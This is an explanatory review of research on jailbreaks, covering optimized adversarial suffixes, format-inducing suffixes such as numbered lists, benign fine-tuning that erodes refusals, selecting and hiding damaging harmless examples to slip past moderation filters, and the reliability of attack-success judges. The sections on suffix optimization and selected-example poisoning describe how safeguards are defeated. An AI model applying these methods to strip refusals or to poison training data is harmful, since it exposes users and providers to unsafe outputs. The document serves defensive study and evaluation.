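# Data-based defenses against jailbreaks that work through harmless features

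## Harmless features, jailbreaks and the defenses under test

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an AI chat model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks disguise the request, but others leave it unchanged and strengthen some harmless property of the answer, such as a numbered-list format, until that property outweighs the model's tendency to refuse. Fine-tuning, the extra training customers use to adapt a model, can create the same weakness even if the training data contain nothing harmful. Researchers have tried to fix this by removing suspicious examples from the data, adding safety examples, or training the model on jailbreak prompts until it refuses those too.

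### How a chat model learns to refuse, and how it unlearns it

A developer first trains a language model on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). This task doesn't distinguish helpful answers from dangerous ones. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, name the two most common ways to address this. In instruction tuning, the developer continues training the model on requests paired with good answers, and the good answer to a harmful request is a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Meta used both methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from 2023 that appears often in this literature.

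A model's tendency to refuse is statistical, and the model itself contains no list of forbidden topics. It refuses because its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, make a refusal the most likely continuation of a harmful request. Anything that makes another continuation more likely can therefore defeat the refusal.

Fine-tuning is more training of the same kind on a much smaller dataset. In the setup of Qi and colleagues, each of the *m* examples has a system prompt *s* (standing instructions), a user message *u* and a target answer *a*. Training looks for the change Δθ to the weights θ that minimizes

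$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta),$$

which means that it makes the target answers as probable as it can. Refusal appears nowhere in the formula. If the examples include no harmful requests, the objective gives the model no reward for keeping its refusals and no penalty for losing them.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, after which it followed nearly any harmful instruction. Ten examples without explicitly toxic content, written to make the model prioritize obedience, had much the same effect. Ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly, which people use without bad intent, also weakened refusal, though less.

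That last finding has held up on newer models, with qualifications. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests seven chat models, mostly using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 of its LoRA runs and raised compliance with harmful requests by a median of 22 percentage points. Data for a narrow task mostly changed refusal by only a few points, but GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model. Changing the random seed could move the result by as much as 26 points, so a modest difference between two single runs is weak evidence of a real effect.

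### Adversarial suffixes

Changing the prompt can also make a refusal unlikely, without changing the model's weights. An adversarial suffix is a string of text, or a sequence of vectors, that an attacker finds by optimization and appends to an otherwise unchanged request so that the model answers it. The suffix usually looks like gibberish to a human.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known method for finding an adversarial suffix. GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its response by agreeing to help, rather than to give any particular harmful answer, because a model that has begun by agreeing tends to go on to comply. Tokens are discrete, so the search cannot improve a suffix through small continuous changes, a difficulty that had defeated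 earlier automatic attacks. GCG uses the model's gradients to estimate which single-token swaps would make the agreeing opening more probable, tests a sample of those swaps, keeps the best one and repeats.

The search can also run over many requests at once. Zou and colleagues optimized a single suffix on 25 harmful requests, and it made Llama-2-7B-Chat comply with 84% of 100 others. Suffixes found on open models also worked, to varying degrees, on commercial models whose weights the researchers didn't have.

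An attacker who has the weights can optimize the vectors that the model uses to represent tokens, instead of searching for words. This is easier because vectors can change by small amounts, but nobody can type such a suffix into a chat window. High success rates for vector suffixes are therefore better evidence of what is possible inside a model than of what an outsider can do to a deployed one.

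GCG and fine-tuning both minimize the negative log-probability of some target text. Fine-tuning does this by changing the model's weights, and GCG does it by changing part of the prompt. This similarity makes it less surprising that both can cause the same behavior.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) provides some evidence of what an adversarial suffix does inside a model. It describes the refusal direction, a direction in a model's activation space that separates refusing from complying. The researchers ran 128 harmful instructions through Qwen 1.8B Chat with no suffix, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of equal length as a control. The adversarial suffix reduced activity along the refusal direction to roughly the level of harmless requests. The experiment used one suffix on one very small model, so it illustrates a mechanism but does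 not establish how general it is.

### The same request with and without a list

Llama 2 tells a joke when asked for one but refuses to tell a racist joke. In *Adversarial Suffixes May Be Features Too!*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated such requests with a suffix that makes the model answer in a numbered list. They didn't write the suffix as an instruction but optimized it on harmless questions with harmless answers in numbered points. With the suffix added, Llama 2 answered both requests with a numbered list and no longer refused the one for a racist joke.

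The list format in this example is a *prompt-independent feature*, a property of the answer that can be induced whatever the prompt asks (Zhao and colleagues write "sample-agnostic"). Here it is also a *dominant feature*, one that shapes the output more than the request does. A prompt-independent feature is not always dominant. In the experiment in which a list format overrode refusal, a poetic style was just as easy to induce but left Llama 2's refusals almost intact.

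### Two routes to harm

A feature can get its strength from the prompt or from the model's weights. A suffix in the prompt affects only the conversation that contains it. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the model refuses less on every later request, with no suffix needed. Even without an attacker, a company could accidentally weaken its assistant's refusals by fine-tuning it to answer in numbered steps.

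Companies that sell fine-tuning as a service may reject harmful datasets, but *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) points out that someone can select the examples in a harmless dataset that damage safety most. Format also seems to matter. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites earlier work in which lists, bullet points and mathematical formats tended to do the most harm.

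Each of the defenses under test is aimed mainly at one of the two routes.

| Defense | Route | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation filter | Fine-tuning | Rejects training examples with harmful content |
| Similarity screening | Fine-tuning | Finds and removes harmless examples that resemble harmful ones inside the model |
| Matched safety examples | Fine-tuning | Adds refusals of harmful requests in the same style as the other data |
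| Adversarial training on suffixes | Prompt | Trains the model to refuse requests that carry an optimized suffix |
| Adversarial training on internal states | Prompt | Trains the model to behave safely while its activations are disturbed |
| Consistency training | Prompt | Trains the model to respond to an altered prompt as it does to the plain one |

A filter on fine-tuning data does not stop a suffix attack on the original model. The effects of adversarial training before release might survive a customer's fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning objective has no term that preserves them. A provider can impose the first three defenses on its own service, but someone who has downloaded a model's weights can leave them out when training it.

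### Attack success rates and their judges

The usual measure of a jailbreak is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers. For a test set *D*, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) writes it as

$$ASR = \frac{\sum_{d} I(Q_d)}{|D|},$$

where *I* is 1 if a judge counts the attempt *Q* on request *d* as a success and 0 if not. Many studies take *D* from AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful instructions that Zou and colleagues compiled.

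The attack success rate (ASR) can change with the counting rule, even when the model stays the same. Some studies average over attempts, while others count a request as a success if any attempt works. Zou and colleagues measured an ASR of 47.4% on GPT-3.5 with a single suffix, and 86.6% when success with any of several suffixes was enough.

The other is the judge, the method for deciding whether an attack succeeded. Early studies searched answers for stock phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), for example, counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of about thirty strings, including apologies and the word "illegal". This rule counts gibberish as a success, but counts a full set of instructions as a failure if it mentions that the act is illegal. Qi and colleagues instead had GPT-4 score harmfulness from 1 (refusal) to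 5 (full compliance), using the usage policy, the request, the answer and a rubric. ASR and harmfulness scores can rank attacks differently. When Zhao and colleagues compared two attacks on Llama 2, GCG had the higher ASR (76.7% against 69.4%) but the lower average harmfulness (2.94 against 3.66).

Model judges make errors too. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, checked four automated judges against human labels on 596 answers. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Three general chat models prompted to act as judges caught between 6% and 65%. Putting one sentence of refusal before a harmful answer flipped 39% to 88% of the chat models' correct verdicts. Those three were small open models, and Gao did not test GPT-4-class judges, which many of the studies on harmless features use. Larger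 judges may also be unreliable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a case in which a rule-based judge gave ASRs of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order. Comparisons are most reliable within one study and under one judge, and even there a gap of a few points is weak evidence.

A low ASR is also easy to achieve, since a model that refuses every request scores zero. Evaluations therefore need to measure how useful the model remains and how often it refuses harmless requests (over-refusal), as well as ASR.

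### The robust image dataset of 2019

The hope that better data could remove this kind of weakness comes from image recognition. Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, pictures with changes too small for people to notice that nevertheless switch the classifier's verdict. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the cause lies largely in the data. They defined a feature as a function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. With labels *y* of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label,

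$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0,$$

and robust if it stays useful after an adversary has made the worst change δ from a permitted set Δ,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, including faint patterns that an adversary can reverse.

To test this, they rebuilt the training set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, using a robust classifier. This classifier had undergone adversarial training, meaning training on images altered to fool it. For each original image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the robust classifier's internal representation of it matched that of the original. They gave the adjusted image the original's label. The new images carried mainly the features that the robust classifier used. They then trained a new classifier on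 these images in the ordinary way.

The classifier trained on the rebuilt images scored 85.4% on unaltered test images and 48.2% under a weak attack, compared with 95.3% and 4.5% after ordinary training on the original photographs. As a control, rebuilding the images with a non-robust classifier instead of the robust one reduced accuracy under attack to below 1%. Changing only the data therefore improved robustness a good deal, but less than adversarial training, which reached 82.5% under the same attack. The method also needed an adversarially trained model to rebuild the images.

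Later work has narrowed the claim further. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that classifiers trained on robust datasets of this kind showed limited robustness under a stronger suite of attacks, and hardly any when they learned by methods other than ordinary supervised training. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial examples exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights rather than any feature of the data. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, and no cleaning of the data would remove such examples.

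The step from images to chat models is harder still. People don't miss the features that Ilyas and colleagues removed, because those features look like noise to them, but chat users often ask for features such as numbered lists. Zhao and colleagues note that many fields, such as law, have distinct writing styles, and a customer who fine-tunes a model on legal documents wants that style. The definition of robustness does not transfer neatly either, because it depends on a set Δ of permitted changes. For a photograph, Δ can be every change too small to see, but a suffix can be any text, so there is no obvious way to limit Δ.

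The list format has no bearing on whether a request is harmful, so it is not a bad feature in the 2019 sense of an unreliable clue to the right label. It does damage only when it is strong enough to prevent a refusal. A data-based defense for chat models therefore has to keep the feature and change how it interacts with refusal, so that the model still writes lists for people who want them but refuses harmful requests, even when they ask for a list.

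## The experiment in which a list format overrode refusal

The clearest evidence that a harmless format can defeat refusal comes from *Unleashing the Unseen*, the paper with the numbered-list jokes. Zhao and colleagues at Singapore Management University first posted it in October 2024 as *Adversarial Suffixes May Be Features Too!* and published it under the new title in March 2026 in the Findings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. They used suffixes to induce harmless formats, looked for formats in suffixes that came from harmful data, and then fine-tuned models to use formats.

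### The Poem and Structure datasets

The researchers picked 1,000 harmless prompts at random from Alpaca and had Llama-2-7B-Chat rewrite the answers, once as verse and once as numbered points. GPT-4 then filtered out harmful or low-quality examples, leaving the Poem and Structure datasets. Both datasets share the same source of questions, the same rewriting model and the same filter, so Poem is a good control for Structure.

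The Structure answers are lists even when a list isn't needed. Alpaca's own answer to a question about the capital of France is one short sentence. The Structure answer names Paris in its first point, then adds that the capital is a city and not a country, and that it is in France.

However, the two datasets differ in more than layout. The instruction for Poem requires only couplets or four-line stanzas and a lyrical tone. The instruction for Structure requires two to four numbered points, brief explanations, a neutral tone, safe answers and, for any process, step-by-step instructions. Structure therefore teaches the model to write like a how-to guide as well as to number its points, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

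### Suffixes from harmless data

Zhao and colleagues captured a format in a suffix by appending the same suffix to every question in a dataset and adjusting it to make the dataset's answers as likely as possible. One suffix can't hold the answers to 1,000 unrelated questions, so this process favors what the answers have in common, which is mainly their format. The researchers made some suffixes from real tokens and others from vectors that didn't have to correspond to tokens.

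They appended each suffix to 500 harmless Alpaca prompts to measure how often the answer had the right format, and to the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench to measure the attack success rate (ASR). GPT-4-turbo judged both. People also checked the formats, and their figures for Llama 2 and Mistral were within three percentage points of GPT-4-turbo's.

| Model and suffix type | Poem: answers in verse | Poem: ASR | Structure: answers in points | Structure: ASR |
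|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, vectors | 96.4% | 3.8% | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, tokens | 88.4% | 0.0% | 87.0% | 67.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, vectors | 85.4% | 5.4% | 94.4% | 93.6% |
| Mistral-7B, vectors | 94.4% | 89.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Mistral-7B, tokens | 77.0% | 66.8% | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| Vicuna-7B, vectors | 95.6% | 91.8% | 97.8% | 98.4% |

On Llama 2, the Structure and Poem vector suffixes induced their formats about equally well, but Structure made the model answer nearly every harmful request and Poem almost none. Their average harmfulness scores were 4.91 and 1.08. Users could type only the token suffixes, and with those the model answered 67.8% of harmful requests for Structure and none for Poem.

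On Mistral and Vicuna, verse also overrode refusal. Whether a format is dominant therefore seems to depend on the model as well as the format, and a model with weak refusals may comply when a prompt uses almost any strong style. The evidence for this is thin because the paper reports no ASR for Mistral or Vicuna without a suffix. Zhao and colleagues describe Mistral as weakly aligned, and it may have answered many of these requests anyway.

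The experiment also lacks a comparison with a plain written request to answer in numbered points. If Llama 2 still refused when given such a request, the format alone could not explain the 99.4%, and the optimized suffix must contain something else.

The judge may have contributed to the contrast between lists and verse. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to restyle answers as bullet points, news or stories, which hardly changed how people labeled them. Storytelling added 12 to 24 percentage points to the share of harmful answers that three automated judges missed, while bullet points helped the judges. A harmful poem might likewise look milder than a harmful list. But GPT-4-turbo rated 89% of Mistral's answers with the Poem suffix as harmful, so it could recognize harm in that setting. An effect as large as the storytelling one could explain some of the gap in harmfulness on Mistral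 (3.58 for Poem, 4.94 for Structure), but not the 96-point difference in ASR on Llama 2.

### Suffixes from harmful data

Zhao and colleagues then reversed the experiment. They optimized suffixes on 1,000 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, as in an ordinary jailbreak attack. They appended these suffixes to harmless questions to see whether the answers had anything in common.

One vector suffix produced answers that looked like programs in BASIC, an old programming language with numbered lines, and another made the model repeat itself. GPT-4-turbo found the expected feature in about 54% of the answers with each suffix, and human readers found it in 61% to 63%. Both suffixes had an ASR of about 90% on Llama 2. A token suffix gave bullet points in 79% of harmless answers and had an ASR of 77.8%. The best token suffix the team got from harmful data had the same ASR, so the two are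 probably the same suffix. The Structure token suffix, which came only from harmless data, had an ASR just ten points lower.

A storytelling suffix fits the theory less well. Its attack success rate was 93.5%, higher than that of the BASIC and repetition suffixes, but fewer than 30% of the answers to harmless requests read like stories. Its visible style can't have defeated refusal in most cases, unless that style was much stronger on harmful requests.

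The researchers found these suffixes by reading answers and looking for patterns. They report that some suffixes had no recognizable feature, but they don't say how many they examined or what share had one. The experiment therefore shows that a jailbreak suffix can carry a recognizable format, but not how common this is. Suffixes made with GCG may work differently. In *From Stories to Features* (2026), they shifted internal activity in several models toward concepts related to harm, such as harmful-content generation and secret disclosure, before the model began its answer. GCG optimizes on harmful requests, so this result may not apply to a suffix like Structure. Nobody seems to have checked whether Structure activates the same concepts.

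### Correlation as a measure of dominance

Zhao and colleagues' explanation for the contrast is that the Structure suffix influences the model more than the request does, while the Poem suffix does not. They measure this using the last hidden state, the vector from which the model computes the probabilities of the next token. They record it for the prompt alone (*H*ₚ), for the suffix alone (*H*ₛ) and for the two together (*H*ₚ₊ₛ), and compare these vectors using the Pearson correlation,

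$$r(X,Y) = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(X,Y)}{\sigma_X\,\sigma_Y},$$

which is 1 if the coordinates of two vectors rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship. If *H*ₚ₊ₛ correlates more strongly with *H*ₛ than with *H*ₚ, they call the suffix dominant. The values below are for Llama 2.

| Suffix | Correlation with the prompt alone | Correlation with the suffix alone |
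|---|---|---|
| Twenty exclamation marks | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Poem (vectors) | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| GCG suffixes, each made for one prompt | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Structure (vectors) | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Repetition (vectors) | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| BASIC (vectors) | 0.17 | 0.83 |

(The caption of the paper's figure for the last two suffixes swaps the labels, so that the high values appear to belong to the prompt. The plots and the main text agree with the table here.)

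The pattern fits the theory. The exclamation marks barely change the model's state, Poem leaves it close to that of the harmful request, and the suffixes that break refusal move it toward the suffixes' own states. Still, the measure supports a weaker claim than "dominance".

The two correlations are not shares of influence, and for Poem they add up to 1.49. Three correlations between the same three vectors also constrain each other. If *a* and *b* are the two values in a row of the table, the correlation between the prompt's state and the suffix's state must be at least

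$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

For Poem this is about 0.25, assuming both values come from the same set of vectors. So the Poem suffix and the harmful request produce somewhat similar states even when the model processes them separately. Some of the 0.54 may reflect that similarity rather than any influence of the suffix.

A correlation also gives no special weight to the part of the state that matters for refusal. If refusal depends largely on one direction, a suffix could defeat it with a small change to the state, while a much larger change could leave it intact. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a more direct measure, the similarity between the model's state and the refusal direction. The three most successful suffixes reduced that similarity a lot, and the three least successful reduced it only slightly.

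A correlation also does not establish a cause. To establish one, researchers would have to change the internal state directly, for example by moving it toward the state the Structure suffix produces without adding the suffix, and see whether the model stops refusing.

The published values offer little evidence for testing this explanation. Zhao and colleagues write that features from harmful data dominate more and so give higher success rates, but the Structure suffix has a lower suffix correlation and a higher success rate than the BASIC and repetition suffixes. They also report correlations only for Llama 2. The Poem suffix did break refusal on Mistral and Vicuna, so if dominance is the reason, its correlation with the combined state should be higher on those models than on Llama 2, which would be easy to check.

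### Fine-tuning on the same formats

In the last experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained the formats into five models by fine-tuning them on Poem and Structure, and on two more datasets of 1,000 examples each, Repeat and BASIC. Repeat and BASIC contain a model's answers to harmless prompts with the repetition and BASIC suffixes added, again filtered with GPT-4. The baseline was fine-tuning on 1,000 random Alpaca examples. Before fine-tuning, none of the models answered any of the harmful test requests. The table gives the ASR after fine-tuning, with no suffix in the prompt.

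| Training data | Llama 2 | Llama3-guard | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Alpaca | 20.2% | 21.9% | 12.1% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Poem | 14.2% | 12.3% | 0.09% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| Structure | 80.4% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 75.2% | 72.7% |
| Repeat | 89.0% | 99.0% | 75.4% | 70.2% | 73.5% |
| BASIC | 52.3% | 98.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 99.2% |

The 0.09% for GPT-3.5 is probably a misprint, since a single success in 520 requests would be 0.19%. The harmfulness score in that cell, 1.19, would fit an ASR of about 9%.

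Llama 2 lost a fifth of its refusals on random data alone, so 80.4% overstates what the list format added. Poem is the better comparison, and Structure is at least 66 points above it in all five models. The paper gives one figure per cell and doesn't report how much repeated runs vary. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable*, the random seed alone could move the result by 26 points, so the differences between Poem and random data may be due to chance. The gap between Poem and Structure is much too large to be explained by seed variation.

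The results for Repeat and BASIC are harder to interpret because the answers came from a model under a jailbreak suffix. The suffix could have left other features in them that neither GPT-4 nor a human reader would notice. The first version of the paper included a Story dataset made in the same way, which gave an ASR of 91.9% on Llama 2 and 96.3% on GPT-4o-mini, even though its suffix seldom produced stories. Zhao and colleagues suggest that features from harmful data correlate more strongly with harm, and that some features may have no style a person would recognize. Generating BASIC-style answers with a plain formatting instruction, as with Structure, would help separate the effect of the visible format from that of other features. Until then, the 99.2% for BASIC on GPT-4o is weaker evidence than it looks, and Structure is the best evidence that an ordinary format can override refusal.

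### Why lists and not verse?

A better explanation of why the list format overrode refusal and verse did not has to identify which property of lists competes with refusal. Calling lists "dominant" only restates the difference.

One possible explanation is that lists resemble harmful answers, which often explain how to do something dangerous in numbered steps. Zhao and colleagues suspect their search on harmful data arrived at bullet points because many harmful prompts involve step-by-step instructions, which a suffix that induces steps helps elicit. If so, the list format is harmless in itself but associated with harmful answers, and pushing a model toward numbered steps would also push it toward the kind of answer an unsafe model would give. By contrast, few harmful answers in the training data are likely to be poems.

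Another possible explanation is that a list takes up the place where a refusal usually starts. Llama 2 tends to refuse in its first few words, and an answer that must begin with "1." has already passed that point. GCG exploits the same weakness when it searches for a suffix that produces an agreeing opening. The five printed samples from the BASIC dataset also fit this explanation, since they all open by offering an answer, with words such as "Here's" or "Let's". A poem, unlike a list, leaves room for a refusal in its first line. Knowing whether Llama 2's refusals under the Poem suffix were in verse would help, but the published format ratings cover only harmless prompts.

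Both accounts could be true, and the paper doesn't test either, but they call for different remedies. If the problem is resemblance to harmful answers, screening for that resemblance should find the dangerous examples. If the problem is the opening words, the training data would need examples of refusals within a list, which a model could learn from. Training on a dataset of numbered poems would be one way to tell the accounts apart, because the poems would open like a list but contain no instructions.

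### GPT models as filter and judge

Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4 to remove harmful training examples and GPT-4-turbo to classify the trained models' answers as harmful or harmless. A type of harm that both models fail to detect could stay in the training data and also go uncounted in the results. Undercounting harmful answers would make the attack look weaker than it is. Harm left in the training data matters more, because the main claim is that the data are harmless, and the paper reports human checks only of the formats. The filter also wasn't very strict about quality, since one surviving Structure answer says that DNA contains deoxyribose "instead of deoxyribose".

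The prompts and answers printed in the paper are plainly harmless, and a few missed examples would not easily explain why Structure did so much more damage than Poem after the same filtering. The ASR figures are less certain. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed pieces of text before or after 600 model replies and checked whether the verdicts of eight automated judges changed. Most judges' verdicts hardly changed, but GPT-4o-mini had a weakness that shrank about tenfold when the grading prompt told it to ignore tone. Zhao and colleagues' grading prompts contain no such instruction.

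### Defenses and detection

The only safeguard in these experiments is the GPT-4 content filter. After training on filtered data, GPT-4o still answered 72.7% of harmful requests, up from none. Zhao and colleagues call for better defenses but don't test any. Other researchers have tried ranking harmless examples by their similarity to harmful ones, and *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) adds safety examples in the same style as the rest of the data.

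No later detector appears to have adopted the correlation measure to catch suffixes in use. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) instead tracks how uncertain the model is about each successive token and looks for a sudden change. On six models, this identified suffixes better than earlier methods based on how improbable the text is. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) trains a classifier on patterns in hidden states and attention, but its tests leave out optimized suffixes such as those from GCG.

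Using the correlation to detect jailbreaks has practical problems. Computing it requires knowing where the request ends and the suffix begins, and a deployed system receives both as one string. The entropy method estimates where a suffix starts, so it could perhaps supply the dividing point. Even then, an ordinary request for a numbered list might also strongly influence the model's state, so a detector could flag harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues don't report the correlation for such a request.

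## Moderation filters on fine-tuning data

A company that sells fine-tuning can check a customer's data before training, usually with a moderation filter, a classifier that estimates whether text contains harmful content. Filtering Zhao and colleagues' Structure dataset with GPT-4 didn't protect GPT-4o, and a more accurate filter probably wouldn't have helped, because the examples contained little or nothing harmful.

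### What a content filter checks

OpenAI's moderation model returns an overall flag for a text, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm. Perspective, another widely used tool, scores toxicity from 0 to 1. Guard models such as Llama Guard are language models that label text as safe or unsafe. A fine-tuning service can run one of these tools on every training example and reject the file if too many examples fail.

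Moderation filters classify only the text of an example, so the result is the same whichever model will train on it. But the damage an example does to a model's safety depends on how it changes that model's weights. For example, a question about how many strings a violin has, with the answer "Four", is harmless under any content policy, but training on it can make a model slightly more likely to answer questions directly, including ones it should refuse. A stricter threshold wouldn't solve this, because it would mostly reject more ordinary text that mentions violence or drugs.

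In 2023, moderation tools did not flag examples that Qi and colleagues had written to make a model prioritize obedience, according to a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Those examples had a suspicious purpose, but later work used data that people had written for ordinary reasons.

### One hundred harmless examples

In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, Guan, Hu and colleagues measured how much harmless examples can damage a model's safety when chosen for that purpose. They started with Alpaca and Dolly, which contains about 15,000 instructions and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks, and removed explicitly harmful text by keyword. They then scored the remaining examples using the model's gradients to find outliers, and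 fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the top 100.

GPT-4 rated the model's answers to the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a benchmark with 11 categories of harm. The average harmfulness score was 1.18 before fine-tuning, on the usual scale from 1 to 5. After fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples it was 3.55. The harmless datasets gave these scores:

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
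| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| The whole dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| 100 selected examples | 3.47 | 3.71 |

Each figure is an average of three runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.29, so the gap between random and selected examples is too large to be due to chance. The selected examples did about as much damage as openly harmful ones. They did far more damage than the full datasets they came from, which suggests that the other examples dilute their effect.

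A model can average about 3.5 on HEx-PHI without helping with every dangerous request, since the benchmark includes tailored financial advice and political campaigning alongside malware and child abuse. Guan and colleagues print six answers from a model trained on their selected examples. Three are lists of stocks or cryptocurrencies, one with 75 entries and many repeats. Four of the six are numbered lists, although the training examples were not selected for that format. Six answers are too few to show that the list format caused the compliance, but the pattern resembles the one in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

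More than 90% of the examples that an earlier version of the score selected had another harmless feature in common, a very short answer like the one about the violin. Fine-tuning on them also weakened refusal, but the model then answered harmful requests in a word or two, which limited the practical harm. Random examples with answers of fewer than four tokens had a similar effect. Guan and colleagues explain this with earlier research in which safety training mainly affected the first few tokens of an answer. Training on an answer only a few tokens long therefore changes the part where a refusal would begin. This supports the idea that a list defeats refusal by taking up the opening words, but doesn't test it directly.

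A fine-tuning service can't ban all training data with short answers or fixed formats, because some legitimate tasks need them. OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* recommends the method for classification, where the right answer is often a single word, and for generating content in a specific format.

### What the moderation tools found

Guan and colleagues ran five moderation tools on their selected examples and on a standard harmful dataset. Perspective gave the selected examples much lower toxicity scores, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged far fewer of them. The three guard models gave the clearest result:

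| Guard model | Flagged out of 100 harmful examples | Flagged out of 100 selected examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 91 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 94 | 0 |
| WildGuard | 95 | 0 |

The guard models caught nearly all the harmful examples and correctly labeled the others as harmless. Comparing the selected examples with random ones from Alpaca and Dolly could show whether the selected ones score even slightly higher for toxicity. If they don't, no threshold on a toxicity score can separate the two groups.

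Later studies agree. *DataShield* (2026) lists Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation tool among the filters that miss safety-degrading examples. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that weakened small models' refusals with just ten harmless question-and-answer pairs, and recommends monitoring the training process as well as the data. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) includes direct responses and records of software tools failing to run among the possible sources of damage, and a content policy would forbid neither. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

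### Selected examples inside an ordinary dataset

A fine-tuning job with only 100 examples might attract attention, and it produces a poor model. On MT-Bench, a test of general usefulness, Llama 2's score fell from 5.40 to 3.85 after training on the selected Alpaca examples and to 3.48 after training on the selected Dolly examples. Random examples lowered the score further, to 3.61 for Alpaca and 2.91 for Dolly, so a provider could not use a drop in quality to identify which customer had chosen the data to cause harm.

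Guan and colleagues therefore also hid selected examples in an ordinary dataset. When the selected examples made up 1% of a set of 2,000 Dolly examples (about 20), the fine-tuned model was considerably more harmful than one trained on random examples alone. A filter that counts violations would find none, and a person checking a random sample of 50 examples would see an average of 0.5 selected examples.

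The harm from the mixed dataset was greater with smaller batches. A batch is the group of examples a model processes before each update to its weights. Guan and colleagues warn that people with limited hardware may face a higher risk because they often have to use small batches. They don't establish the reason for the greater harm, but a selected example in a small batch has a larger share of the update, and the model makes more updates in one pass through the data. In training on the 100 selected examples alone, however, harmfulness peaked at batches of 10 to 20 rather than at the smallest size.

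Harmfulness also rose with the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and then leveled off. A lower rate could be a simple defense, since a provider can impose it on every job without identifying the bad examples, but it may make the model learn the customer's task more slowly.

A low learning rate is less helpful if the model has already lost its refusals. In another experiment, Llama 2 was trained on the 100 selected examples and then on 2,000 clinical questions and answers. Its harmfulness score was 3.39 at the lowest of three learning rates in the clinical stage and 2.78 at the highest, compared with 1.31 after training on the clinical data alone. Larger updates undid more of the damage, but none of the three rates brought the score down to the clinical-only level. A provider that lets customers fine-tune a model in several stages would therefore need to check the model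 as well as the latest training file.

Examples selected with Llama-2-7B-Chat also weakened refusal in four models from other families or generations, and in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Someone attacking a commercial service might therefore be able to choose data without access to its model. A provider might also defend a large model by using a small one to find dangerous examples.

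### Five safety examples and the claim that most defenses fail

Guan and colleagues write in their abstract that "most existing mitigation strategies fail to defend against this attack". Their results support this claim for moderation tools but are much more encouraging for safety data.

Adding even five safety examples to the selected data consistently lowered harmfulness. The experiments used 5, 10, 20 or 40 examples from one of two datasets. Adding more examples from a dataset by Bianchi and colleagues kept lowering harmfulness, but adding more from BeaverTails, a larger safety dataset, sometimes raised it slightly.

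Most of the "safe" answers in the Bianchi dataset are refusals, such as one declining to write a list of the worst insults. Many of the BeaverTails answers labeled safe are merely harmless. One explains how Greenland got its name, and another responds to a question about taking candy from a child with friendly advice on bargaining. A content filter would pass both kinds of answer, but Guan and colleagues suspect that the neutral ones give the model little guidance about harmful requests. This is plausible, since a refusal in the training data makes the model more likely to refuse, while a harmless answer to a dubious question may make it less likely to.

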